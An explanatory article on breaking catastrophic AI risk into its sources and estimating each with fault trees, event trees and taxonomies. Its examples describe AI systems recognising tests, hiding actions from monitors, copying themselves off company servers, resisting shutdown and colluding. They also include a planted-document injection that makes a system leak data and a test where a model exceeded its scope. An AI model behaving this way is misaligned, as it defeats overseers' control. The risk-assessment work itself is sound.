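# Breaking catastrophic AI risks into their sources and evaluating each source separately

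## What it means to split a catastrophic AI risk into its sources

A catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes, or helps cause, harm on the scale of millions of deaths or severe disruption of the global order. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can work out its probability by counting past cases. Engineers had the same problem with reactor meltdowns, so they divided the disaster into the conditions and events that could produce it, estimated each one, and worked out how the estimates combine.

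In one example, loss of control, a company trains a capable AI system and loses the ability to restrain it or shut it down, and the system causes mass harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks that researchers commonly discuss.

### The trouble with a direct estimate

Expert estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from AI, often called "P(doom)", cover almost the whole possible range. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Structured discussion does not necessarily close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration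 on AI Risk* describes an exercise with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong track records, gave 0.12%.

Those two figures differ by a factor of more than 160, but almost nothing that happens in the next few years would show which is closer to the truth. Even a century without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, because the people who said 20% already gave that outcome an 80% chance.

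The numbers are also hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation. There is no standard method for estimating its probability. Each person combines their own judgements about how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to make AI pursue the intended goals, and how well governments will respond. Two people who both say 10% may disagree on all three. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats such estimates as speculation expressed in numbers.

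Nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, so *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) turns to simulated failures in contained environments. In one group of scenarios, models pursue hidden objectives while their outputs appear compliant. In another, several AI systems cooperate to get around a constraint that none of them could easily overcome alone. Such behaviour is only part of the catastrophe, but researchers can measure it in a laboratory.

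### Risks, sources and intermediate risks

Much of the vocabulary for describing sources of risk comes from ISO 31000, the international guideline on risk management, which defines a risk source as anything that, alone or in combination, can give rise to a risk. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) apply this vocabulary to AI developers. They define a risk as the possibility that an undesired event will occur. They say they use "catastrophic risk" loosely, to mean widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the world's social and political order. The term also covers human extinction. An assessor needs a more precise definition before estimating probabilities, because a threshold of one million deaths gives a different probability from a threshold of one hundred million.

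The ultimate risk is the catastrophe whose probability the assessment is meant to estimate, in this case mass harm after a developer loses control. Its sources within the model include the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its tools, access and setting let it do). Sources outside the model include competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety, which Koessler and Schuett describe as particularly important.

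People easily confuse a source of risk with the risk itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, say the leading AI companies do this in their safety frameworks, which set thresholds for what a model can do but none for the harm that might follow. Chin separates the two by listing a hazard, an event and a consequence for each risk. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge. That knowledge may never lead to the event, which is the release of an agent, or to the consequence, which is mass injury and death.

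A risk source can have its own sources. A developer might lose control of a model because its monitoring missed what the model was doing. The monitoring might have missed it because the model could recognise when it was being tested, or because the company had rushed the monitoring system into use, perhaps in response to a rival's product launch. Koessler and Schuett conclude in a footnote that it often makes sense to assess a risk source as an intermediate risk. For example, monitoring that misses a dangerous action is a source of the catastrophe, but it is also an undesired event with its own causes and probability. A team can therefore study it without settling any questions about the catastrophe itself.

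Analysts have to stop splitting sources at some point. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a training text for US nuclear regulators, advises those who want to calculate a probability to stop at the level of components for which they can obtain failure data. Someone studying a telephone, for example, does not need to consider its atoms. This advice is harder to follow for AI, because data are scarce at every level, but it gives a reason to prefer a source that somebody can test over one that only sounds more fundamental.

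### The probability that the method needs

Putting the parts back together takes a few ideas from probability theory. The conditional probability of an event is its probability given that another event has occurred. The joint probability of several events is the probability that they all occur. For two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 10 chance of evading its developer's monitoring, and that if it does, the developer has a 1 in 2 chance of failing to shut it down in time. The probability of both is 1 in 20.

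Two events are independent when learning that one occurred leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The assessor can then multiply their ordinary probabilities to get the probability that both occur, and so use evidence from common events to estimate the chance of something nobody has ever seen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an assessment of accidents at American nuclear power plants, illustrates this with coin tosses. The chance of heads on one toss is 0.5, so the chance of fifty heads in a row is 0.5 to the fiftieth power, or about one in a thousand million million. Poker works in the same way. Four of a kind comes up about once in 4,000 hands, so two in succession should come up about once in 16 million pairs of hands.

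Safeguards on an AI system are rarely fully independent. In the example above, suppose that shutdown fails only when monitoring has already failed. The overall probability that shutdown fails is then 1 in 20, which is also the probability that both safeguards fail. An assessor who assumed independence would multiply 1 in 10 by 1 in 20 and get 1 in 200, which is ten times too low. Assuming independence leads to the same kind of error when safeguards share a cause of failure, such as one overstretched security team responsible for both.

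When any one of several events is enough to cause the harm, the assessor adds:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which both occur. Analysts often leave it out when the probabilities are small, because it hardly changes the result. With large probabilities, leaving it out can produce a large error. For example, 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 1.3, which is impossible for a probability, while the correct answer for independent events is 0.88.

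Whether to multiply or add the failure probabilities of a system's parts depends on how the system fails. Vesely and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers installed side by side, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. If the system goes down only when both fail, and the failures are independent, the probability is one in a million. If either failure is enough, it is about 2 in 1,000, two thousand times higher. Their own estimate falls between these figures, because an amplifier that goes dead leaves the other working, but one that short-circuits brings the whole system down. They assumed that 90% of failures were of the harmless kind, treated the rest as fatal, and got 2 in 10,000. Anyone who relies on two AI safeguards likewise has to ask whether one can fail in a way that disables the other.

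### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree is a diagram for reasoning backwards from a failure to its causes. The analyst writes the failure at the top, lists its possible direct causes below it, and then does the same for each cause. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, while an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough.

One fault tree in the *Reactor Safety Study* starts with the loss of electric power to a plant's safety equipment. The equipment needs alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch it on. Losing either is enough, so an OR gate joins them. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 2 in 1,000. The plant loses alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail, so an AND gate joins those two failures. The analysts kept breaking failures into their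 causes until they reached ones with usable statistics, such as pump failures, valve failures and operator mistakes.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early tree of this kind for AI. Their top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans, which comes about by repeated self-improvement. Two things must both be true: the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity, and it acts unsafely. The first requires that

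- such self-improvement is possible;
- somebody builds an AI that can begin it;
- containment fails.

The second requires that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, that the AI does not make its own goals safe, and that nothing deters it. All six conditions must hold. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

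In an event tree, the analyst starts from a first event and works forwards, following what happens as each safeguard works or fails. In the reactor study's simplified example, a large pipe breaks, and the outcome then depends on electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity and the containment building. Four systems that can each work or fail give sixteen possible sequences. But none of the other three can operate without power, so the eight sequences that include a power failure collapse into one, leaving nine.

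An event tree for loss of control might begin when a model copies itself to a server outside the company. Suppose the developer has a 1 in 5 chance of missing this. If the developer misses it, the model has a 1 in 4 chance of obtaining enough money and computing power to keep running, and if it keeps running, a 1 in 50 chance of causing mass harm. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying these invented figures gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that an escape leads to mass harm. A full estimate also needs the expected number of escapes per year, so Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the frequency of the first event, times the probability of the whole sequence, times the size of the harm.

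The reactor team had planned to rely on fault trees, but found that they worked well for analyzing the failure of a single system but poorly for interactions between several. It therefore combined the two diagrams, using event trees to lay out the possible accidents and fault trees to estimate the chance of failure at each branch.

### From reactors to AI

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) traces the idea to a 1953 memorandum from General Electric, long before the study that made it famous. General Electric ran the US government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, and its head of statistics there proposed examining each event in the chain leading to a disaster separately, then combining the results. Eight months later the company gave up on producing realistic figures. Its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure, their data did not suit the purpose, and neither the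 statisticians nor the engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics. Fault trees came in the 1960s from aerospace, where engineers had used them on the Minuteman missile.

The *Reactor Safety Study* began in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and took three years and about four million dollars. The team had to estimate the risk indirectly because about fifty plants of the relevant type were running in the United States and none had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. They put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics said the summary presented such numbers too confidently, but the method remained in use after the dispute.

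*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the aerospace and chemical industries then refined these techniques and built them into regulation. It also explains why applying them to AI is a large step. The classical method assumes that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system fails. That is reasonable for a cooling circuit, but much less so for a general-purpose AI model that people use in ways its makers never considered. Fault trees and event trees are still a reasonable starting point for AI, but Koessler and Schuett suspect that they may be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve interacting technical, economic and political factors.

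### What the division is for

The main advantage of splitting a catastrophic risk into its sources is that some of the parts can be checked. For example, a developer can test how often its monitoring misses a planted violation, even though nobody can test a 5% chance of catastrophe. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts of harm. A warning that AI will "significantly" increase damage from cyberattacks is almost impossible to refute, but if the forecast is a tenfold increase, flat yearly losses would give people reason to review it.

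Splitting the risk into its sources also shows where people disagree. Barrett and Baum mention some writers who doubt that humans could ever build a self-improving superintelligence, and others who think a sufficiently intelligent AI would become cooperative on its own. Both groups would give a low probability of catastrophe, but for unrelated reasons that a single estimate would hide. A demonstration of rapid self-improvement should raise the first group's estimate, but not necessarily the second's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability into four components and reports that, as far as is known, nobody had yet asked experts to estimate them.

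Splitting a risk into its sources can also help with prevention. If a route to catastrophe requires every condition in a tree to hold, preventing any one of them blocks that route. Barrett and Baum attach possible interventions, such as review boards for risky research, to particular points in their tree. Murray and colleagues look for bottlenecks, such as a capability that opens up several pathways at once. They add that a capability may be of little concern alone but become dangerous in combination with another, which is a reason to evaluate combinations as well as individual sources.

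Splitting a risk into its sources helps to the extent that some branches of the tree rest on tests, incident records or well-understood engineering, and that the assessor makes clear which ones do not. If every figure in the tree is speculative, the total is too, and the objection to direct estimates applies equally to it.

The assessor first states the ultimate risk exactly, including the level of harm and the time period. The assessor then identifies the sources and the pathways from them to the harm, estimates each source from the available evidence, and records how the sources influence one another. To measure how much AI adds to an existing danger, Murray and colleagues first estimate that danger without AI. Finally, the assessor combines the estimates, with their uncertainty, and compares the result with the level of risk that the company or regulator will accept.

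## Dividing the risk into sources

### Fixing the ultimate risk

Before dividing a risk, the assessor has to decide which harm to assess, how large it must be, when it would have to happen by, and what to compare it with. These choices determine which sources belong in the assessment.

Loss of control shows why the choice of harm is important. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for companies that make the most advanced AI models, defines it as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. This can happen without anyone dying. An assessor who treats loss of control as the ultimate risk can therefore stop at the failed shutdown, while one assessing the risk of mass deaths must also include the sources that matter afterwards, such as the model's access to weapons or the fragility of a power grid.

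Definitions of scale also differ. Koessler and Schuett speak of several million deaths, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses a threshold of about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, but counts everyone affected, including survivors. Under that definition, a cyberattack that shut down banking for a billion people might qualify as a catastrophe even if it killed hardly anyone.

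The time period an assessment covers affects its list of sources because some sources work slowly. A model could copy itself out of a company in an afternoon, but an economy would take years to become so dependent on AI that people could not do without it. An assessment of risks through 2100 therefore has to consider this dependence, which one that stops at 2028 can largely ignore.

Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level after them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that AI companies increasingly use marginal risk instead, the difference a model makes relative to some baseline. Companies do not agree on the baseline, which may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. A moving baseline can hide a large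 increase in risk. If each new model adds 10% to the risk posed by the one before, every increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was. Keeping the baseline fixed at one date avoids this problem.

The assessor must also decide whose actions to include. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. They also find little guidance on where to draw the boundary when other firms adapt a model and build it into their own products.

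A complete definition might be the probability that, by the end of 2030, a model built by this company escapes human control and within a year causes at least one million deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

### Four ways to divide a risk

An assessor can divide the same risk by its alternative pathways, its successive steps, the kinds of sources it comes from, or the people and stages involved in making and using a model.

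Alternative pathways are different routes to a catastrophe, any one of which is enough to cause it. Koessler and Schuett describe a 2022 typology by Clarke with four routes to an existential catastrophe: a power-seeking AI takes over, AI makes another existential risk worse, AI worsens the conditions that give rise to such risks, or powerful AI systems come into conflict with each other. A list like this keeps an assessor from concentrating on one dramatic story. However, the routes share causes, such as competition between companies, which could make all four more likely but has no obvious place in the list. *The AI Risk Spectrum* handles this by listing competition, accidents and corporate indifference as "amplifiers", separate from its three categories of risk, which are misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and systemic risks.

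An assessor can divide a risk into successive steps by listing what has to happen along one route to the harm, as in an event tree. The list shows where somebody could intervene, but it contains only the steps its author thought of and doesn't include other ways a model could cause the same harm.

Sorting sources of risk by kind separates, for example, a model's capabilities from its propensities and affordances. This helps in planning tests, since measuring a capability takes a different experiment from measuring a propensity. But the resulting list doesn't show which sources come first or which have to combine.

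Sources of risk can be divided by the people involved and the stages of a system's life. Koessler and Schuett recommend covering every stage, from data and computing power through training, testing and deployment to monitoring, and all the main people and organisations, including engineers, managers, users, rival companies and governments. This division makes it easy to see who could act on each source. It works less well for problems that nobody in particular causes, such as a race in which each company hurries because the others do.

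The loss-of-control catastrophe defined above looks quite different under two of these divisions. With invented details, the steps might be:

1. Training gives the model a goal that its developer did not intend.
2. The model recognises tests and behaves well in them.
3. The company lets it run code on its servers.
4. The model copies itself to a computer outside the company.
5. It obtains enough money and computing power to keep running.
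6. It causes mass harm before anyone can stop it.

A division by the people involved might produce this list:

- The training team rewards the model for appearing to finish its tasks.
- The testing team leaves it unattended between shifts.
- Managers bring the launch forward after a rival's release.
- Security staff do not check what the model sends out of the building.
- Customers connect it to their payment accounts.

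The list of steps includes the model's ability to recognise tests and its need for computing power, which the list of people leaves out. The list of people adds the unwatched hours between shifts and the early launch. The lists also help explain each other. For example, the model needs money to keep running, and a customer who has connected it to a payment account has already given it a way to get some.

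### The fishbone method

The fishbone method, also called Ishikawa analysis, is a simple way to find sources by working backwards from a risk. As Koessler and Schuett describe it, a team writes the risk at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws the main categories of cause as bones branching off the spine. Within each category, the team asks "why?" or "how might that occur?", writes down the answer as a cause, and then asks the same question about that cause. When the answers stop being useful, the team checks the diagram for consistency and completeness, then discusses which causes are most important.

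Common categories of causes are machinery, people, surroundings, methods, management and money. In aviation, for example, the head might be a tyre failure. Under machinery, the cause might be mismatched tyres, which resulted from somebody replacing an old tyre with a newer version.

Koessler and Schuett suggest using the method before testing an AI model that can act on its own. The head could be "the model avoids being shut down". One bone could stand for the model's capabilities and propensities, another for the researchers and another for the test procedure. Under researchers, the team might ask whether the model could talk somebody out of shutting it down. Under procedure, it might find that nobody watches the model during shift changes, perhaps because the company has no rules for them, which it can fix. If the team asks "why?" again and the only answer is that everyone is busy, it can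 stop there.

A fishbone diagram can show only causes that lead in a line towards the head. It cannot represent a feedback loop, such as when one company shortens its safety tests because a rival has done so, and the rival then shortens its own tests again. Koessler and Schuett consider the method unsuitable for competition between companies.

The results also depend on the chosen categories. A team that leaves out a category for customers will probably find no causes involving them. A team that borrows its categories from aviation has to decide whether a model that pursues goals belongs under machinery or people. Even with good categories, the exercise may only organise what the team already knew, especially if its members have thought about the problem for years. Still, the exercise takes little time to try.

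### Building a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a set of categories that an organisation keeps and reuses. Strictly speaking, risk managers derive taxonomies from data and typologies from concepts, although many people use "taxonomy" for both. Koessler and Schuett consider typologies more suitable for AI catastrophes, because no data exist on them, and taxonomies more suitable for the sources of those catastrophes, because some of them have already been observed.

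To build either, a team collects every risk and source it has already identified, groups them, and looks for missing items. Teams usually aim for categories that don't overlap and that together cover everything. They can then subdivide the categories. For instance, aviation's classification of human mistakes splits unsafe acts into errors and violations. Errors may involve decisions, skills or perception, and violations may be routine or exceptional.

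Crossing two sets of categories in a grid can expose gaps. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a grid to sort published scenarios of AI catastrophes that nobody intends. One axis was the technical cause: the developer rewards the wrong behaviour, the model learns the wrong goal even though the rewards are correct, or both. The other was the path to disaster, which was either an AI seeking power or several AI systems interacting. They found power-seeking scenarios for every technical cause, but no scenarios of interacting systems in which a model had learned the wrong goal. An empty cell may mean that the combination is impossible or that nobody has thought of it yet.

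Koessler and Schuett apply the same idea to a 2018 typology by Avin and colleagues, which classifies global disasters by the critical system affected, the way the harm spreads and the reason prevention fails. The only AI catastrophe Avin and colleagues mention is the use of AI in weapons. But combining food supply with people's tendency to trust machines too much suggests another, in which food supply chains come to rely completely on AI and then break down.

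Taxonomies take a lot of work (Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models has 23 authors), and their categories never fit perfectly. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks found many that did not clearly belong in any single category. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, uses categories only as a search aid, and some sources belong in more than one. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk, because a single one will probably miss something important, and to review them regularly, for example every three or six months.

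### The categories in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has its own division of risk by kind of source. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models with fines. The Commission's AI Office is due to review the Code at least every two years.

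The Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. When it looks for these other risks, it considers the following sources, though the European Commission treats the list as open-ended.

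| Kind of source | Sources in the Code (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Cyberattack; weapons of mass destruction; serious violation of fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; autonomous operation; learning new tasks; long-term planning; reasoning about itself, including recognising tests; evading oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; handling text, images and other media; using tools; controlling physical systems |
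| Propensities | Departing from human intent; departing from human values; using capabilities harmfully; producing false information; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; disregard for the law; seeking power or resisting changes to its goals; colluding with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with them |
| Affordances and other sources | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; ease of running at scale; release strategy; level of human oversight; removable safeguards; exposure to theft or leaks; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the surroundings; lack of transparency; interaction with other AI systems; inappropriate use |

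CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies therefore have to examine more than what a model can do. The last row of the table is the most mixed, since access to tools is an affordance in the ordinary sense, while the balance between attackers and defenders depends largely on the outside world. Some entries also overlap. For instance, the list includes both exposure to theft and weak infrastructure security, which is one reason a model might be exposed. The list is useful for finding sources of risk, but an assessor who added up probabilities for every entry would count some causes more than once.

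For each risk it identifies, the company must also write scenarios and do risk modelling, which means specifying the pathways through which the risk could lead to harm. The modelling must use methods that are at least state of the art, build on the scenarios, and take account of the information the company has gathered, including model test results. The Code does not prescribe a particular method. The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, but it can do so in words such as "unlikely" and "high", without calculating a probability.

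### The neglect of affordances

Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or automating AI research, and on propensities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. The frameworks are less systematic in covering affordances and the setting in which people use the model. The examples they cite include 2025 frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI.

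This is a serious gap because the same model can pose very different risks in different settings. A model that only answers questions in a chat window needs a person to carry out its suggestions. If the same model can run code on a company's servers, a mistake or a hostile instruction may take effect before anyone reads it. A test of the model's knowledge would give the same score in both cases. Ziosi and colleagues classify the gap as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that companies are not applying principles that risk managers already broadly agree on.

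An assessor can partly correct for this by describing a setting alongside each capability. The description should cover which tools the model has, who can use it, who monitors it, and what changes when another company builds it into a product.

### Searching by aspects of the system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic search. It divides an AI system and its surroundings into "aspects" of four types: capabilities, domain knowledge (such as expertise in biology), affordances, and impact domains (the areas of life where harm occurs). Unlike the EU list, it has a category for knowledge and none for propensities. It divides each category into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally single hazards. The hazards it lists are only examples, and assessors add others that fit the system they are assessing.

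In one technique, bottleneck analysis, the assessor imagines a single aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, holds everything else fixed, and asks which new harms become possible. For example, the assessor might ask how strong a reasoning skill has to be before the model can deceive people strategically, or how far society's shared knowledge would have to weaken before existing AI could exploit it.

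The assessor also considers whether harm would come from the system doing something well or badly. A model that plans skilfully but misunderstands the side effects of its plans combines the two. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to produce the larger harms. Harm from competence is also harder to test for, because a model that succeeds at something harmful may pass every test designed to catch errors.

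Finally, the assessor looks at pairs of aspects that could be more dangerous together. The work grows quickly, since the 37 sources in the EU list would give 666 pairs and 7,770 combinations of three. For the larger combinations, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest starting from known or imagined threats instead of going through them all. Their example is a model with advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. If it lacked any one of these, it could not plan the same sophisticated attack.

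### Tracing pathways forwards and backwards

Wisakanto and colleagues connect a source to a harm by tracing a pathway with six elements. The pathway starts with an aspect of the system and a hazard that arises directly from it. Intermediate steps then lead to a hazard close to the victims, and finally to the area of life it harms. The sixth element is the mechanism by which the risk spreads or grows along the way.

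In one of their examples, an AI system can add outside documents to the store of information it consults. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, which the system adds to the store. Later the system retrieves the document while handling a routine query, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to someone who should not have it, causing a loss of privacy.

An assessor can search for such pathways from either end. Working forwards, the assessor might start from advanced reasoning, which might let the model exploit a security flaw. That could disrupt critical infrastructure and so harm society. Working backwards, the assessor starts from a harm such as the mass manipulation of a population. That would require advanced psychological modelling, which would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. If the backward search leads to a source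 that the assessor did not consider when working forwards, the forward search was incomplete.

Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth over detail, arguing that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their method is therefore better suited to finding sources of risk than to producing a precise probability for any one of them.

Chin draws pathways as flowcharts, with one example scenario for each of six catastrophic risks. The two for loss of control have little in common:

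- **Sudden loss of control.** The hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it creates biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin takes the scenario from a work of fiction. The safeguards come mainly at the start, where a company could halt development.
- **Gradual loss of control.** The hazard is AI that is good at many ordinary tasks. It displaces human workers until people cannot afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. Most people want capable AI, so the safeguards come later, in how society adopts it and provides for people's needs.

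An assessor who put both under one heading would combine risks that need different evidence and different safeguards. The gradual pathway might not even count as a catastrophe under a definition based on deaths.

Chin also traces environmental harm to energy-intensive data centres, and geopolitical conflict to an unstable international situation in which almost any event could start a war. Neither hazard is a model capability, so a company that searched only for dangerous capabilities would miss both. The flowcharts help check that a chain runs all the way from hazard to harm, but Chin assigns no probabilities, so they don't show how much each pathway contributes to the total risk.

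### When to stop dividing

Reactor engineers stop dividing a risk when they reach parts with failure data, and their rule can be adapted for AI. Analysts can sensibly stop at a source they can estimate from tests or other evidence, if splitting it further would change neither the estimate nor anyone's decision. For example, a company that has measured how often its monitoring misses planted violations can stop there, unless the misses have two causes that need different fixes.

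Some sources remain untestable however finely the assessor divides them. They should stay in the assessment, marked as matters of judgement, because dropping a source for lack of evidence has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

### Avoiding double counting

Overlapping categories do little harm during a search for risks. Wisakanto and colleagues allow some overlap on purpose, because it broadens coverage and makes interactions easier to study. But overlap leads to double counting when the assessor adds probabilities. Suppose there is a 4% chance that thieves steal a model this year, and that they could do so only by exploiting weak security. A team that lists "theft of the model" and "loss of the model through weak security" separately, at 4% each, and adds them will get 8%.

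The assessor therefore has to tidy the list after the search and before the estimate. Precise wording helps, because an entry like "weak security" has no clear probability, unlike "an outsider copies the model by the end of 2027." The assessor merges entries that describe the same event and, if one entry causes another, puts them in order on the same pathway. A source that contributes to several pathways should have a single entry that they all share.

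Whole pathways can also overlap. If criminals steal a model and then lose control of it, the disaster could count as either misuse or loss of control. A fixed rule, such as classifying each case by its first event, prevents counting the same disaster in both totals.

### Testing for gaps

A good check on a list is to divide the risk a second way and try to place every item from one division in the other. This works better than rereading the list, since psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when whole branches are missing from a fault tree. In the example above, the unattended hours between shifts had no place in the list of steps, which suggests the list needs a step for what happens when the model acts unobserved.

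Engineers also use a check called the hazard and operability study, which Ziosi and colleagues include in their review. A team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system and asks what would happen. Applied to the monitoring of an AI model, "no" might mean that the monitoring system is switched off during an update, "more" that there are more alerts than the staff can read, and "less" that the monitors see only part of what the model does.

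The assessor can also check that real cases from incident databases each have a place in the division, though this catches only some of the gaps. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicized incidents, which are not necessarily the most likely or most severe. The databases also cannot contain kinds of failure that have never happened. The list should therefore end with an entry for unidentified sources, with a probability above zero.

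## Assessing each source on its own

### Turning a source into a question

To turn an entry such as "weak monitoring" into an answerable question, the assessor has to name the event, system, setting and time period, and say how to find the answer. For example, the question might be "When a model running on the company's servers copies files without permission, how often does the monitoring system in use in January 2027 fail to raise an alarm within an hour?" The security team can answer it by staging 1,000 such violations and counting the misses.

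The probability of a step on its own usually differs from its probability given the earlier steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitors miss 50 of the 1,000 planted violations, or 5%. In 40 of the 1,000 cases the model disguised what it was doing, and the monitors missed 20 of those, or 50%. The 5% figure measures how well the monitoring works in general. But on a pathway where the model has already begun to hide its actions, the right figure is 50%, and using 5% would make that pathway look a tenth as likely as it is.

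Earlier steps can also lower the probability of later ones. A company that notices a model's escape within minutes is less likely to fail to shut it down than one that finds out a week later. In cyberattacks, which Jackson and colleagues use as their example, the later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones have. Attackers who get past the first defences are also likely to be more skilled than those who don't, so an average over all attackers would understate their chance of succeeding at the next step.

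A question about a later step should therefore state its condition, for example: "Assume that the model has copied itself to an outside server and the company does not know. What is the chance that it is still running after 30 days?" Without a stated condition, experts supply their own, and two of them may give different numbers only because they imagined different circumstances. (Asking how every event would change every other event, whatever the order, is the task of cross-impact analysis.)

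### Why a dangerous capability does not measure a risk

How much harm to expect from a dangerous capability depends on who can use the model, whether any of them try to cause harm, and what stands in their way. Murray and colleagues quote a simple formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that separates these questions:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

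Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01. Multiplying them gives 0.0009, or 9 in 10,000. If a new test then proves that the model has the capability, the first probability rises to 1, but the result rises only to 10 in 10,000. Better access controls that halve the chance of misuse would halve the result. So once a model clearly has a capability, further tests of that capability add little to the estimate, and the assessor learns more by studying the other two factors.

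### Model evaluations

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Success on a task shows that the model can do it under the test's conditions. Failure is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because it might succeed with better tools, more time or different instructions, or might have held back deliberately.

Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for much of their evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, the evaluation group METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. This evidence is enough to compare a model with earlier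 ones, but an error in the developer's figures could carry over into the outside assessment.

Tests of propensities produce rates, which are useful for estimating probabilities as long as the assessor records the conditions of the test. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. The result is therefore a probability conditional on that setup, and the rate could be very different among ordinary customers, who use the model for other tasks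 with safeguards on.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. An assessor who suspects it should treat a low rate of bad behaviour in tests as a lower bound on the rate in actual use.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI. It reflects the risk more closely than a benchmark score does, because it tests the person as well as the model.

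*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. This finding applies only to planning with the models of that time, and it does not show what a group would achieve with a newer model or more time. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon, or other ways of using a model to cause mass harm.

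The assessor also needs to know a group's chance of success without AI. If AI doubles that chance from 10% to 20%, it adds ten percentage points, but if it doubles the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it adds only 1 in 10,000. A report that AI makes success "twice as likely" could describe either case. Volunteers in a study may also have less skill, money or patience than real attackers, so their chance of success without AI may not apply directly to real attackers.

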